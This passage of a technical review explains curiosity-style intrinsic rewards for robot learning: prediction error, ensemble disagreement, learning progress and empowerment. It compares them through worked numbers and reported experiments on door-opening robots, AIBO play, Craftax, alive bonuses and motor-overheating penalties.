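Here $f_k$ is the prediction of network $k$, $\bar f$ is the average of all $K$ predictions, and $a$ is the action. When the robot is about to push an unfamiliar object, the five predictions differ. When it is in front of the screen, all five networks eventually predict the average image, so their predictions agree even though they are all wrong about the next picture.

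If each network just learns the average of the images in its sample, the disagreement after $n$ views is roughly the variance of the images divided by $n$. With a variance of 0.9, the disagreement falls from 0.009 after 100 views to 0.0009 after 1,000. Real networks are likely to reach agreement more slowly. If they also receive the current image as input, every input is new, and they agree only after they have learned to ignore the image.

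Five networks with the same design can also agree on a wrong prediction, for example that a glass door is open space. The robot then gets no bonus for walking up to the door, even though doing so would correct the mistake. Training five predictors takes more computation than training one, but *InDRiVE* (2025), which applies the method to autonomous driving, limits the extra computation by using small predictors that work on a compressed description of the scene.

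The formula doesn't contain the next observation, so a program can compute the bonus before the robot moves and calculate directly how a slightly different action would change it. Pathak and colleagues used this calculation to train the policy without the usual trial and error, though only over short horizons.

### Rewarding improvement

Learning progress removes the reward for noise most directly, because it depends on how fast the error is falling. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, define it as

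$$r_{\text{int}} = \bar e(t - \tau) - \bar e(t)$$

where $\bar e$ is the recent average error in situations of the same kind and τ is typically 15 examples. If the average falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the reward is 0.1. In front of the screen it is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. A skill that the robot has already mastered also gives 0, so the reward favours activities that are neither too easy nor impossible.

Their simulated robot had two wheels, a loudspeaker and a toy that reacted to the pitch of its sounds. One range of pitches made the toy move at random, another made it jump to the robot, and a third made it stop. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy. It began with random actions, then concentrated on the pitches that made the toy jump to it, which always brought the distance close to zero. Once it could predict that, the robot moved on to the pitches that stopped the toy, when the distance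 depended on how the robot drove its wheels. It consistently avoided the pitches that made the toy move at random. Over 100 repetitions, it learned how its wheel movements affected its distance from the stopped toy about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding which activities are "of the same kind". When a robot switches from a hard activity to an easy one, its prediction error drops. If it compared the two errors, it would be rewarded even though it had learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore divide all combinations of sensor readings and actions into regions, each with its own predictor and record of errors. A region splits in two when it holds too many examples.

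Chance can also look like progress. Suppose the error on the screen varies by about 0.1 from one view to the next. Averages over 25 views, taken 15 views apart, will still differ by about 0.02, and half the time the difference will look like improvement. A robot that always chooses the activity with the most apparent progress will therefore sometimes choose the screen. It may also give up too soon on a skill where the error stays flat for a long time before it falls, because at first such a skill looks the same as noise.

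The simulated robot had one sensor reading and three action settings. Ten years later, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues wrote that there was no known computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. This claim is too sweeping for a robot this simple, but the objection was serious for camera images.

The table compares the bonuses in front of the screen under these simple assumptions. The screen counts as one place for the visit count. If every image counted as a new situation, the count would stay at 1.

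| Bonus per view | After 10 views | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count, 1/√n | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Prediction error | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Disagreement | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
| Learning progress | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

### Rewarding control

Empowerment is a measure of how many different outcomes the robot can bring about from where it is. Belikov gives the standard definition:

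$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

The mutual information $I$ measures, in bits, how much the resulting situation $S'$ reveals about the action $A$ that led to it. Empowerment is the maximum of $I$ over all ways of choosing actions. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes.

A robot that can move in four directions has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment in the middle of a grid, because it can reach four cells. In a corner, walls block two of the moves and leave it in place, so it has three possible outcomes and 1.58 bits. A robot lying on its back has 0 bits, because its leg movements change nothing that the measure takes into account. Empowerment can therefore favour being upright without any term for posture.

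The random screen adds no empowerment, because its pictures don't depend on the robot's actions. But a remote control with 100 channel buttons offers 100 distinguishable outcomes, or 6.6 bits, far more than any cell in the grid. This reward wouldn't fade with use, because empowerment depends on what the robot could do, not on what it has already seen. Belikov likewise points out that an agent may stay in a small area as long as it can switch between many situations there.

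Looking further ahead makes the calculation expensive. With four actions and ten steps, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences to compare. A cheaper method for single steps trains an inverse model $q$ to guess the action from the situations before and after it, and rewards the robot with

$$r_{\text{int}} = \log_2 q(a \mid s, s') - \log_2 \pi(a \mid s)$$

Suppose the policy π chooses among four actions with equal probability. The reward is 2 bits if the inverse model assigns probability 1 to the action taken, and 1 bit if it assigns probability one half. The average reward never exceeds the true empowerment, but it can be far below it when the inverse model is poor.

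*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards in simulation. Each agent explored with one reward and trained a world model, and the researchers tested how well that model prepared the agent for tasks. Curiosity rewards, such as prediction error and disagreement, did best overall. Rewards for control, which include empowerment, did poorly when agents learned from images in Craftax, a game about gathering materials and making tools. The researchers suspect this is because mutual information is too hard to estimate from images.

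Plain prediction error did especially well in Craftax, even though it also rewards noise. The more elaborate bonuses are designed to avoid that problem, but some environments have little noise, so a designer may want to check how random the robot's surroundings are before training five predictors.

### Attraction to danger

Burda and colleagues noticed something odd about their RND agents. Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often went on playing with things that could kill it. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Agents behaved similarly in *Pitfall!*

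The researchers' tentative explanation is that dangerous situations are hard to get into, so they are rare in the agent's experience, and RND gives a larger bonus for what is rare. A simple bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of steps already spent in a place, illustrates the size of the effect. An agent that has spent 1,000 steps in a safe corridor gets 1/√1000 = 0.03 for another step there. If it has survived only three steps beside the skull, it gets 0.58 for another one there, or 18 times as much. Places where the agent dies sooner stay novel for longer, because it spends fewer steps there on each visit.

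The treatment of death in training made this risk cheaper. Burda and colleagues let the return from the bonus continue past the end of each game, so that dying did not cut it off. Suppose an agent earns a bonus of $b$ per step, and after dying it has to cross 50 steps of familiar rooms that earn nothing. With γ = 0.99, death costs it

$$b\,\frac{1 - 0.99^{50}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 40\,b$$

If death ended the bonus for good, an agent would lose 100*b* by dying. The researchers deliberately let the bonus continue after death. They argue that an agent that could lose all its future bonus by dying would be too cautious to attempt a difficult jump into a secret room, and their agents did find more rooms when the bonus continued.

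Curiosity can also keep an agent alive. In the study of 54 environments, the agents received no signal that they had died, so death was "to be avoided only if it is boring". It usually was, because the agents returned to the start of the game, where they could predict everything. In *Breakout*, for example, losing the last life replaces a complicated pattern of bricks with the familiar full wall, so the agent learned to stay alive.

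None of these bonuses measures damage, however. They discourage death only when it leads to something familiar, such as a game's starting screen, and a robot that breaks its leg doesn't return to a starting screen. Oudeyer and colleagues warn that a robot rewarded for prediction errors might discover that running fast into a wall produces an unpredictable bounce, and keep doing it. Rewarding learning progress instead would eventually remove the reward for a bounce that the robot can't learn to predict, but only after many collisions had shown that its predictions weren't improving.

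### Keeping the bonus from taking over

The most obvious remedy is to reduce β during training. Suppose β starts at 0.01 and halves every 1,000 rounds. In the television example, it drops below the limit of 0.0015 after about 2,750 rounds, after which going to the goal is the better policy. The schedule is hard to choose. If the bonus fades before the robot has found the goal, the robot has only a sparse reward it has never received and no encouragement to look for it. If the bonus fades too slowly, the robot spends much of its training watching the screen. Fading also makes curiosity a temporary aid, much like a shaping term, so it doesn't help a designer who wants the robot to remain curious at work.

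Most novelty bonuses shrink by themselves as the robot learns, but a common adjustment can undo this. Raw bonuses vary greatly in size between environments and over time, so designers rescale them. *InDRiVE* subtracts the recent average and divides by the recent spread:

$$r_{\text{norm}} = \frac{r_{\text{int}} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If every raw bonus falls to a tenth of its old value, the average and the spread soon fall by the same factor, and the rescaled bonus is as large as before. A designer who relies on natural fading therefore needs to check that the program lets the bonus fade.

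A bonus can also fade too fast. When Burda and colleagues ran more copies of the game at once, the extra data would have trained the RND network sooner, and the bonus would have faded before the policy could learn from it. To keep the bonus fading at the same rate, they trained that network on no more data than 32 copies would provide. The risk is greater in robot simulators that run thousands of copies.

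Another approach is to keep curiosity and the task apart. Burda and colleagues gave their agent one critic output for the task reward and one for the bonus, and added the two estimates:

$$V = V_{\text{task}} + V_{\text{int}}$$

Using separate outputs for the task reward and the curiosity bonus lets each have its own discount factor and its own rule about death. The agent did best with discount factors of 0.999 for the task and 0.99 for the bonus. The two outputs brought no benefit when both rewards followed the same rules. The agent still has a single policy, which is trained to maximize the sum of the rewards, so a large enough bonus can dominate.

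Keller and colleagues go further and train two policies. An exploration policy receives only the intrinsic reward and collects the experience that trains the world model. A task policy practises inside the world model and receives only the predicted task reward, so designers can deploy it without a curiosity-driven attraction to televisions. When given direct readings of the body's position and movement, many of the task policies performed as well as policies trained on the task in the ordinary way. In Craftax, the best task policy reached 51 percent of the performance of ordinary training.

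Separating the two policies protects the task policy's goals, but the task policy still has to learn from the data that the exploration policy collects. If the exploration policy spends its time watching the screen, that data will contain thousands of examples of static and few of the goal. On a physical robot, the exploration policy would also control the body during data collection, so any attraction to danger would cause damage at that stage.

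Designers can also recast the bonus in the potential-based form that Ng and colleagues proved safe. The robot no longer receives the novelty of its situation at every step, and instead receives the change in novelty. Let Φ be 0.9β at the screen and 0 elsewhere. Arriving at the screen earns 0.99 × 0.9β = 0.891β, and every further step there costs 0.009β. The discounted costs of staying for ever add up to

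$$0.009\,\beta\,(0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = 0.891\,\beta$$

This exactly cancels the gain from arriving, so watching the screen is worth nothing in total, and the goal is the better choice for any value of β.

The bonus cancels only if the amount subtracted when the robot leaves a situation matches the amount counted when it arrived. Novelty changes as the robot learns, so if the program updates its estimate in between, part of the bonus remains. The potential must also be zero at true endings, or the agent could gain reward by dying next to the skull. Prediction error depends on the action and its outcome as well as on the situation, so a designer must first turn it into a rating of situations.

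Even an exact version needs a task reward. Without one, every policy has the same return, so this form can't replace the bonus in experiments like Keller and colleagues', where curiosity is the exploration policy's only reward.

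## Does curiosity help robots learn?

In several experiments, a curiosity bonus helped a robot learn something it otherwise learned slowly or not at all. But the bonus was usually compared with no guidance, and more specific help often worked better when a designer could provide it. Most of the evidence also comes from simulation. A physical robot did the exploring in only three of the experiments below, and a robot is most likely to damage itself while exploring.

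### Exploring with a real body

In 2007, Oudeyer and colleagues put a Sony AIBO, a small robot dog, on a baby's play mat with toys. It could bite one toy and make another swing by hitting it. The robot could not walk. Its three kinds of action were turning its head, hitting with a leg and crouching to bite, and each took about a second. Its three yes-or-no sensors detected a toy in view, something in its mouth and something swinging in front of it.

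The robot chose actions for their learning progress, meaning how fast its predictions of the three sensors were improving. Random actions rarely achieved anything. A bite worked only in the direction of the right toy, and the robot could detect a swinging toy only while looking at it. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the robot went through these activities:

1. a random mix of everything
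2. looking around
3. biting in all directions, mostly at nothing
4. hitting, without looking at the toy
5. looking back and forth around one toy
6. biting the toy that it could bite
7. hitting the other toy while looking at it

Nobody programmed this order. It roughly follows the difficulty of the actions, since looking has two adjustable settings, biting has three and hitting has four.

Each run on the real robot took up to a day, so Oudeyer and colleagues recorded several thousand real actions, built a model of the play mat from them and ran the experiment 200 more times in simulation. The robot went through a period of regularly biting the right toy in every run, and a period of regularly hitting the right toy in 78 percent of runs. Only 34 percent of the runs began with looking and then went from misdirected to well-aimed biting and hitting, so the sequence described above is one of several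 that the method produces.

The experiment shows that a robot can organize its own practice. It is weaker evidence that curiosity is a good way to learn a particular skill, because nobody compared it with a hand-designed reward. An engineer who wanted the AIBO to bite the toy, for example, could have rewarded it whenever the mouth sensor came on. The designers also supplied the biting and hitting movements and put easily recognized tags on the toys.

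In 2019, Pathak and colleagues tested their disagreement bonus on a physical robot, rewarding it when the predictions of several networks differed. They report that the robot learned to interact with objects from scratch, without any external reward. But touching objects is a modest skill, mainly useful if it prepares the robot for a later task.

*Batch Exploration with Examples for Scalable Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares two exploration methods on a physical Franka Panda arm at a desk with a drawer. One version explored by disagreement, and the other used examples of relevant situations as a guide. The version with examples interacted with the drawer about ten times as often. With a model trained on its data, the arm was also 20 percent more successful at closing the drawer. That test had only 20 trials, so if the figure means percentage points, the gap was four trials.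 The disagreement version sometimes closed the drawer despite a less accurate model, because moving the arm in roughly the right direction was enough.

The networks' predictions can differ about many things at a desk, including the arm's own movement, and few of these involve the drawer. General curiosity got the arm moving, but adding a little information about the task made its exploration much more useful.

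### Aiming curiosity at a door

In *Curiosity-Driven Learning of Joint Locomotion and Manipulation Tasks* (2023), Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues built such information into the bonus. Their robot has four wheeled legs and balances on two so that it can use the other two as arms. They wanted it to open doors and move a package from a table to a bin.

The task reward was sparse. For the door, the robot received 1 at every step while the hinge was between about 86 and 120 degrees open, and 0 otherwise. Shaping terms rewarded it for standing and for moving gently. The curiosity bonus was random network distillation (RND), which the last section described, but Schwarke and colleagues computed it from only five numbers:

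- the angles of the hinge and the handle
- the speeds at which they turn
- the distance from the robot to the handle, capped at two metres

The cap stops the robot from earning a bonus by rolling away. Because there were so few inputs, networks with only five neurons in each hidden layer were enough.

Schwarke and colleagues trained the robot in simulation ten times for each task and each reward. They counted a run as successful if the final policy completed the task more than a quarter of the time:

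| Reward | Push door | Pull door | Package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward, no curiosity | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| RND on the robot's ordinary observations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dense reward | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| RND on the chosen numbers, weight 100 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| The same, weight 200 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| The same, weight 300 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The robot learned to stand still when it had only the sparse reward. With the curiosity bonus added, it typically learned to stand, played with the door handle, opened the door slightly and finally discovered the task reward. As the door became familiar, the bonus shrank and the robot concentrated on opening it. Rescaling the bonus, as some earlier methods do, kept it from shrinking.

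The second row of the table, which matters most for designers, shows that the same kind of curiosity failed every time when it applied to everything the robot observed. Schwarke and colleagues attribute this to there being too much to explore and to the observations leaving out important things, such as the angle of the handle, which a simulator knows but the robot can't easily sense.

The researchers call the sparse reward the only task-specific one. This slightly understates the task-specific design, because the inputs to the bonus also change with the task. For the package, they used its velocity and its distances from the bin and the robot's camera. Still, a designer needs less knowledge to list the objects that matter than to describe how to handle them.

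The dense reward easily did best on push doors but failed completely on the other two tasks. Schwarke and colleagues suggest that dense rewards can steer a robot towards behaviour that keeps it from finding the real solution. They describe their dense reward as a naive version of comparable complexity, so a more careful one might have worked on those tasks.

The physical robot then ran the finished policies. It opened a push door more than 15 times and moved packages more than five times, with no failures. These are good results, although a robot that fails one time in ten would still get through 15 attempts about a fifth of the time. Curiosity played no part at this stage because the robot had done all its exploring in simulation.

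### Half the training time

In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) measured how much time curiosity saves. Their simulated robot resembles a small truck crane and must obey commands that combine a verb, a colour and an object, such as "push left green cone". Six verbs, six colours and five objects make 180 commands. The robot practised 60 of them, and the researchers tested it on the other 120.

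It received a reward for carrying out the command. The curiosity bonus measured how much each new observation changed the robot's estimate of its situation:

$$r_{\text{int}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,q(z \mid o)\;\|\;p(z)\,\big]$$

Here $p(z)$ is the estimate before the observation $o$, $q(z \mid o)$ is the estimate after it, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much they differ. If the observation is exactly what the robot expected, the estimates are the same and the bonus is zero.

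After 60,000 practice trials, robots with the full curiosity bonus succeeded at 85.1 percent of the commands they had not practised, compared with 41 percent for robots without it. The robots without it reached 80.8 percent after 120,000 trials, so the bonus roughly halved the training needed in this experiment. Tinker and colleagues conclude that curiosity is "not strictly necessary" but makes learning much faster.

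The most effective version extended the bonus to a simulated tutor's voice. Whenever the robot achieved any of the 180 goals, even the wrong one, the tutor named it. Robots with a bonus for sight, touch and arm position but not for the voice improved less, probably because the tutor spoke only after an achievement, so a bonus for surprising speech rewarded the robot for achieving things. As with the door, curiosity seems to have worked best when the bonus was for something closely connected to the task.

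### Playing with programs

In a newer approach to robot learning, a team of language-model agents writes programs for the robot instead of training a policy. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave such a team a period of play before assigning it any tasks. During play, the team invents a task, writes and runs a program for it in simulation, checks the result and tries again if it failed. It saves successful pieces of code in a library for later use.

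To choose what to practise, the system scores each invented task:

$$\text{score} = \text{novelty} \times 4\,\bar r\,(1 - \bar r)$$

Novelty is the average of $1/\sqrt{n+1}$ over the combinations of object and skill in the task, where $n$ is the number of times the team has tried that combination. The second factor uses $\bar r$, the average success rate of the skills the task needs, and is highest when they work half the time. A task with untried combinations and skills that work half the time scores 1. After three attempts at each combination, it would score 0.5. An untried task whose skills work only 5 percent of the time scores 0.19. The formula combines a count of visits with a preference for medium difficulty, which serves much the same purpose as learning progress.

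Zhang and colleagues compared 50 rounds of this play with 50 rounds on randomly chosen tasks. The table gives the percentage of later tasks completed in simulation:

| System that does the later tasks | No play | Random play | Curious play |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program-writing agent | 23.2 | 24.7 | 32.3 |
| The full team | 36.3 | 38.3 | 44.3 |

The full team with curious play beat the single agent without play by 21 points. Of these, 13 came from using a team, 2 from playing at random and 6 from choosing the play tasks by novelty and difficulty. Curiosity therefore helped, but it accounts for less than a third of the improvement. In one of the six groups of tests, the single agent even did 9 points better after random play than after curious play.

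Zhang and colleagues then loaded the saved skills into a physical robot arm. The arm picked up a cube or put one in a bowl in 31 of 80 attempts, compared with 24 of 80 without the skills. If the skills made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about a quarter of the time. The team also didn't test skills from random play on the physical arm, so this result can't show whether curiosity was responsible.

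Saved skills can also make a robot worse at a task. In a different simulator, the skills raised success at lifting an object with two arms from 5 to 17 of 50 attempts but lowered success at passing an object between the arms from 12 to 10. Zhang and colleagues warn more generally that reusing a skill in the wrong situation can hurt performance.

### Comparing 24 intrinsic rewards

These experiments use different robots, tasks and algorithms, so they can't show which kind of intrinsic reward is best. Keller and colleagues compared 24 intrinsic rewards in one framework. Nine reward curiosity, four reward visits to rarely seen situations, and eleven reward control or distinct skills. They tested all 24 in simulation with DreamerV3, a later version of the world-model algorithm that Wu and colleagues used to teach a robot to roll over and walk.

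The last section reported that task policies often matched ordinary training. That finding comes from 25 movement tasks, each after a million steps of exploration. Keller and colleagues ran a harder test of whether one period of exploration could serve several tasks. They let a simulated two-legged body explore in an environment meant for standing, then used the resulting world model to train separate policies for standing, walking and running. They compared this model with one trained on the experience of an agent rewarded only for standing.

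An agent that learns to stand well collects a lot of experience of standing and little of moving. Agents with intrinsic rewards had no such reason to stay still. The best of their models supported policies that matched or nearly matched those trained directly on each task, even when the agents had only camera images. Curiosity again did best, and the rewards for control again did poorly with images. This is good evidence that curiosity prepares a robot for tasks its designer hasn't chosen yet, although standing, walking and running are closely related.

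Transfer was less reliable for a simulated kitchen arm. It explored in an environment meant for moving a kettle, and the researchers tested it on other kitchen tasks as well. With RND, it succeeded at the microwave task every time. But no intrinsic reward enabled it to open a hinged cabinet, and only one, which was not a curiosity reward, enabled it to work the bottom burner, in 20 percent of attempts.

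The visual game Craftax was harder still. Without practice on the task, even the best method reached only the 51 percent mentioned in the last section, and many of the rewards for rare situations or control did no better than random exploration. The benefit of curiosity was clearer after 500,000 steps of practice, when an agent that had first explored with a method called Never Give Up scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. Never Give Up multiplies two measures of novelty, one relative to the current episode and the other relative to everything the agent has seen.

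Simple bonuses often did as well as complicated ones. The table shows how much exploring first raised the score after a fixed amount of practice, as a percentage of the ordinary training score and averaged over nine settings:

| Basic idea | Simple version | More elaborate versions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 17.7 | 12.8 with a learned summary (ICM), 0.8 (C-TeC) |
| Disagreement | 19.8 | 18.0 (MAX), 10.7 (CIG) |
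| RND | 20.1 | 23.8 (Never Give Up) |

Proto-RL, which rewards rarely seen situations, had the highest average score (25.8) of the methods Keller and colleagues discuss here. Curiosity was the strongest family of methods, but its lead depends partly on how the researchers summarized the results. They picked the best four methods from each family after seeing the scores, and four of the six settings in that summary used the same two-legged body.

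Simulation leaves the most important questions for robotics unanswered. Keller and colleagues leave for future work whether exploring in simulation helps a real robot adapt faster. Their simulated bodies can fall thousands of times without breaking. Their camera images also contain few irrelevant changes, so plain prediction error may do worse in a real room with shadows, people and reflections.

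### Where direct help worked better

Huang and colleagues tested whether a curiosity bonus called RND could replace the upward pull that helped their simulated humanoid learn to stand up. Without the pull, its success rate fell from 94 to 0 percent against a wall and from 98 to 0 percent on a slope, and adding RND left both rates at 0. The robot could already get up from a platform without the pull or RND, so any benefit from curiosity must have come mainly on flat ground.

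A plausible explanation is that a humanoid with 23 joints can lie on the floor in a huge number of unfamiliar positions. A general novelty bonus rewards the robot for trying them, but very few lead to standing. The pull helps with exactly the movement the robot needs.

This was one standard bonus, and a narrower one might have done better. Schwarke and colleagues' results suggest computing the bonus from a few relevant quantities, such as head height. But the task reward already favours a high head, so a bonus for unfamiliar head heights would add little to what the designer had already specified.

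Robots don't seem to need curiosity to learn ordinary walking. The recipes that trained a quadruped in four minutes and humanoids in fifteen contain no curiosity bonus, and neither does the reward Wu and colleagues used to train their quadruped to walk. There are exceptions, such as the humanoid from the first section that barely lifted its feet until its designers rewarded unfamiliar footholds. Nobody tested whether adding a curiosity bonus would have helped or hurt the fast recipes.

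### What exploring costs on hardware

There are few measurements of the wear and breakage that curiosity causes, so researchers have to estimate the damage from how long robots explore and what they do.

Of the burdens of training a physical robot, time is the easiest to estimate. Keller and colleagues' million steps would take 5.6 hours without a break on a robot that acts 50 times a second, or nearly 12 days at the AIBO's pace of one action a second. Tinker and colleagues' 60,000 trials have up to 30 steps each, so they would take up to 21 days at the AIBO's pace, or up to 42 days without curiosity. A bonus that halves the training therefore saves far more time on a physical robot than in simulation, where the 4,096 copies of the Go1 collect a million steps in about five seconds of simulated time.

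Longer exploration also gives a robot more chances to break something. A robot with a 1 percent chance of serious damage each hour would have a 79 percent chance of getting through one day without it, but less than a 1 percent chance of getting through 21 days. Curiosity could raise the hourly risk, as in the last section's example of a robot that keeps running into a wall.

Someone also has to reset the scene between attempts, for example by closing a door the robot has opened or putting a package from the bin back on the table. If that takes a person 20 seconds, 1,000 attempts require more than five and a half hours of work. Most homes and workplaces would need this resetting, but the AIBO experiment avoided it by design, since the robot could not leave the mat and the toys returned to their resting state between actions.

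These drawbacks explain why Schwarke and Zhang's groups let their robots explore only in simulation. Simulation largely removes the risk, but it weakens one of the main arguments for curiosity, that it prepares a robot for things its designer did not foresee, because someone has to build a simulated door before the robot can become curious about it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the available simulations limit the objects and movements their robot can practise with.

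### When curiosity pays

A simple calculation helps explain why curiosity worked for the door but not for the fallen humanoid. Suppose a task has three stages, such as reaching the handle, pressing it and pushing the door, and random movements complete each stage one time in 20. A robot with only a sparse reward must by luck complete all three in a single attempt, which takes 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 attempts on average. If each stage earns its own reward, the robot can learn them one at a time, which takes about 20 + 20 + 20 = 60 attempts plus some practice.

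A correct dense reward does this. Curiosity can do it too, but it also rewards novelties that lead nowhere. If each stage offers $m$ equally interesting novelties and the robot has to lose interest in all of them before moving on, it needs about 60$m$ attempts:

| What guides the robot | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Luck and a sparse reward | 8,000 |
| A correct dense reward | 60 |
| Curiosity with 5 novelties per stage | 300 |
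| Curiosity with 100 novelties per stage | 6,000 |

Real exploration is messier than this, but the pattern matches the experiments. Schwarke and colleagues kept the number of novelties small by limiting the bonus to the door. A humanoid on the floor or an arm at a cluttered desk can encounter many novelties. Tasks with more stages favour curiosity, because each stage multiplies the number of attempts a robot needs if it relies on luck but only adds to the number it needs if it uses curiosity.

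A dense reward is the better choice when the designer knows the stages and can measure progress through them, as with walking or opening push doors. Assistance such as the upward pull is useful when the robot is too unlikely to complete a stage by chance. Curiosity is most useful when the designer can recognize success and name the relevant objects but can't spell out the steps, as with the pull door and the package.

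The other good case for curiosity is a robot whose future tasks are unknown. In Keller and colleagues' Craftax experiments, one agent explored for 5 million steps and then practised the task for 0.5 million. An agent that hadn't explored would have needed about 3.1 million steps of practice to reach the same score. Keller and colleagues describe this as a sixfold saving in task practice, but that figure leaves out the exploration. For a single task, exploring first takes more steps in total, 5.5 million instead of 3.1 million. If the same exploration saved as much practice on a second task, the totals would be roughly equal, at 6 million and 6.2 million steps.

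If the same exploration helped equally with $k$ different tasks, it would save steps when

$$5 + 0.5\,k < 3.1\,k$$

which is true from about two tasks onwards. For ten tasks, the totals are 10 million and 31 million steps. On a physical robot, a step of exploration may cost more than a step of ordinary practice because of breakage and supervision. If it costs five times as much, the 5 becomes 25 and the robot needs about ten tasks to break even.

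This estimate favors curiosity by assuming that a robot without it starts every task from scratch. A robot can often reuse what it learned on one task for the next. Keller and colleagues tested this with an agent that had first learned to stand, but curiosity worked better when the next tasks were walking and running. Experience from the first task may be enough preparation if the later tasks closely resemble it.

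## What does a reward for self-preservation do?

A designer can add a self-preservation term to discourage a robot from breaking its body as it explores. The term rewards the robot for continuing to work or penalizes it for failing to. Most walking robots already have such a term in the alive bonus, a reward that stops when a fall ends the episode.

### How big should an alive bonus be?

A robot early in training might receive penalties that exceed its rewards by 0.1 per step. It would then lose 50 points by staying up for 500 steps, or about 10 with a discount factor of 0.99. Falling at once would end the episode with almost no loss. The best policy is therefore to fall, and training will make falls more likely. An alive bonus above 0.1 per step fixes this because the robot then gains reward for each further step.

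A large bonus causes the opposite problem. Suppose the robot gets a bonus *b* at each step and another 0.5 if it walks. Standing is safe, but walking carries a 1 percent risk of a fall at every step. With γ = 0.99, the two policies are worth

$$V_{\text{stand}} = \frac{b}{1 - 0.99} \qquad V_{\text{walk}} = \frac{b + 0.5}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.99}$$

| Alive bonus | Standing still | Walking |
|---|---|---|
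| 1 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 30 |

With the larger bonus the robot does best by never taking a step. If *w* is the reward for walking and *p* the risk of falling, standing wins whenever

$$b > \frac{w\,(1 - \gamma)}{\gamma\, p}$$

which here means a bonus above about 0.51. A risk of 1 percent per step is typical only of a beginner, since at fifty steps a second it means a fall every two seconds. Once the risk is down to 0.1 percent, the limit rises to about 5, and a bonus of 1 no longer keeps the robot from walking. But a robot that has settled on standing still gets no practice, so its risk may never come down. The discount factor matters too. At 0.97, the value Seo and colleagues preferred for walking, the limit for the beginner is about 1.5, because a robot that looks less far ahead has less to lose by falling.

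An alive bonus also acts as a penalty for falling. Like the simulated ant in the first section, a robot that falls loses all its later rewards, and the lost bonuses alone equal a penalty of b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a bonus of only 1 per step creates a penalty of 100, as much as 200 steps of the walking reward.

### Alive bonuses that nobody wrote

A reward can include an alive bonus even when nobody has written a separate term for it. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this in methods that use a discriminator to compare a learner with an expert, much as Escontrela and colleagues compared a robot with a dog. One common reward in these methods is −log(1 − *D*), where *D* is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a movement is the expert's. This reward is never negative, so the learner gets some reward for every step it survives, however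 badly it moves.

To see how much this mattered, they replaced the discriminator with a constant. It gave every movement a probability of 0.5, so the reward was 0.69 at each step whatever the learner did. A simulated one-legged hopper trained only on this reward reached about a third of the expert's score. Without seeing any demonstrations, it did better than a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly. It could learn only to keep the episode going, which for a hopper means staying up.

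The same formula did badly on tasks that had to be finished quickly. A simulated arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. The arm failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations, because completing the task would have stopped its reward. Another common reward, log D, is never positive. It suits tasks that should end soon, but when the robot is supposed to stay upright, it encourages an early fall for the same reason as in the beginner's case.

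Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by no longer treating the time after an episode as worth zero. Their discriminator also estimates whether the expert would have ended the episode there, and the learner gets a corresponding reward or penalty. With this change, the arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

The finding applies well beyond imitation. The Go1's speed term, for example, is always positive. A Go1 that stands still when the user asks for 1 metre per second collects 1.84 of a possible 5 points per step. Ignoring the other terms, standing is the better choice under the formula above whenever walking carries a fall risk of more than about 1.7 percent per step. A reward like this already contains an implicit alive bonus, and an explicit one adds to it.

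### Motors that overheat

Falls end episodes within seconds, so a learner can easily connect them with what it did, whereas overheating builds up over minutes. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Unitree Go2 quadruped's long walks often end because a few joint motors overheat while the battery still has plenty of charge.

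Penalizing temperature directly hardly works. Suppose a gait will eventually ruin a motor by heating it from 40 to 100 °C, and the first two thirds or so of that rise take ten minutes. The Go1's discount factor gives weight mainly to the next two seconds of reward, and in that time the motor warms by only 0.2 °C. The penalty is therefore almost the same as for a gait that does the motor no harm.

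Ségas and colleagues therefore penalize the final temperature of 100 °C rather than the 40.2 °C. If a gait continues, each motor settles at a temperature that depends on its average squared torque and its speed, both of which can be measured within a single stride. A thermal model uses them to predict each motor's final temperature, and the reward penalizes the hottest predictions. The policy learns to produce less heat and to spread it over more joints, even though it receives no temperature readings. Ségas and colleagues fitted the thermal model on two runs of one robot, and its average error stayed below 1 °C on other robots of the same type, with other gaits, loads and speeds.

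By the test in the first section, this reward is closer to a shaping term than to a drive, because the robot's task is to walk for a long time and a cool motor helps it do that.

Other reward terms for heat have made robots move too cautiously. The reward in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) penalizes overheating with a relaxed version of a control barrier function, a rule that restricts how fast a quantity may approach its limit. A robot carrying 3 kilograms walked for extended periods with every motor below the temperature threshold. But it kept to conservative postures even when its motors were cool, which limited its mobility and hindered it on steep slopes and stairs.

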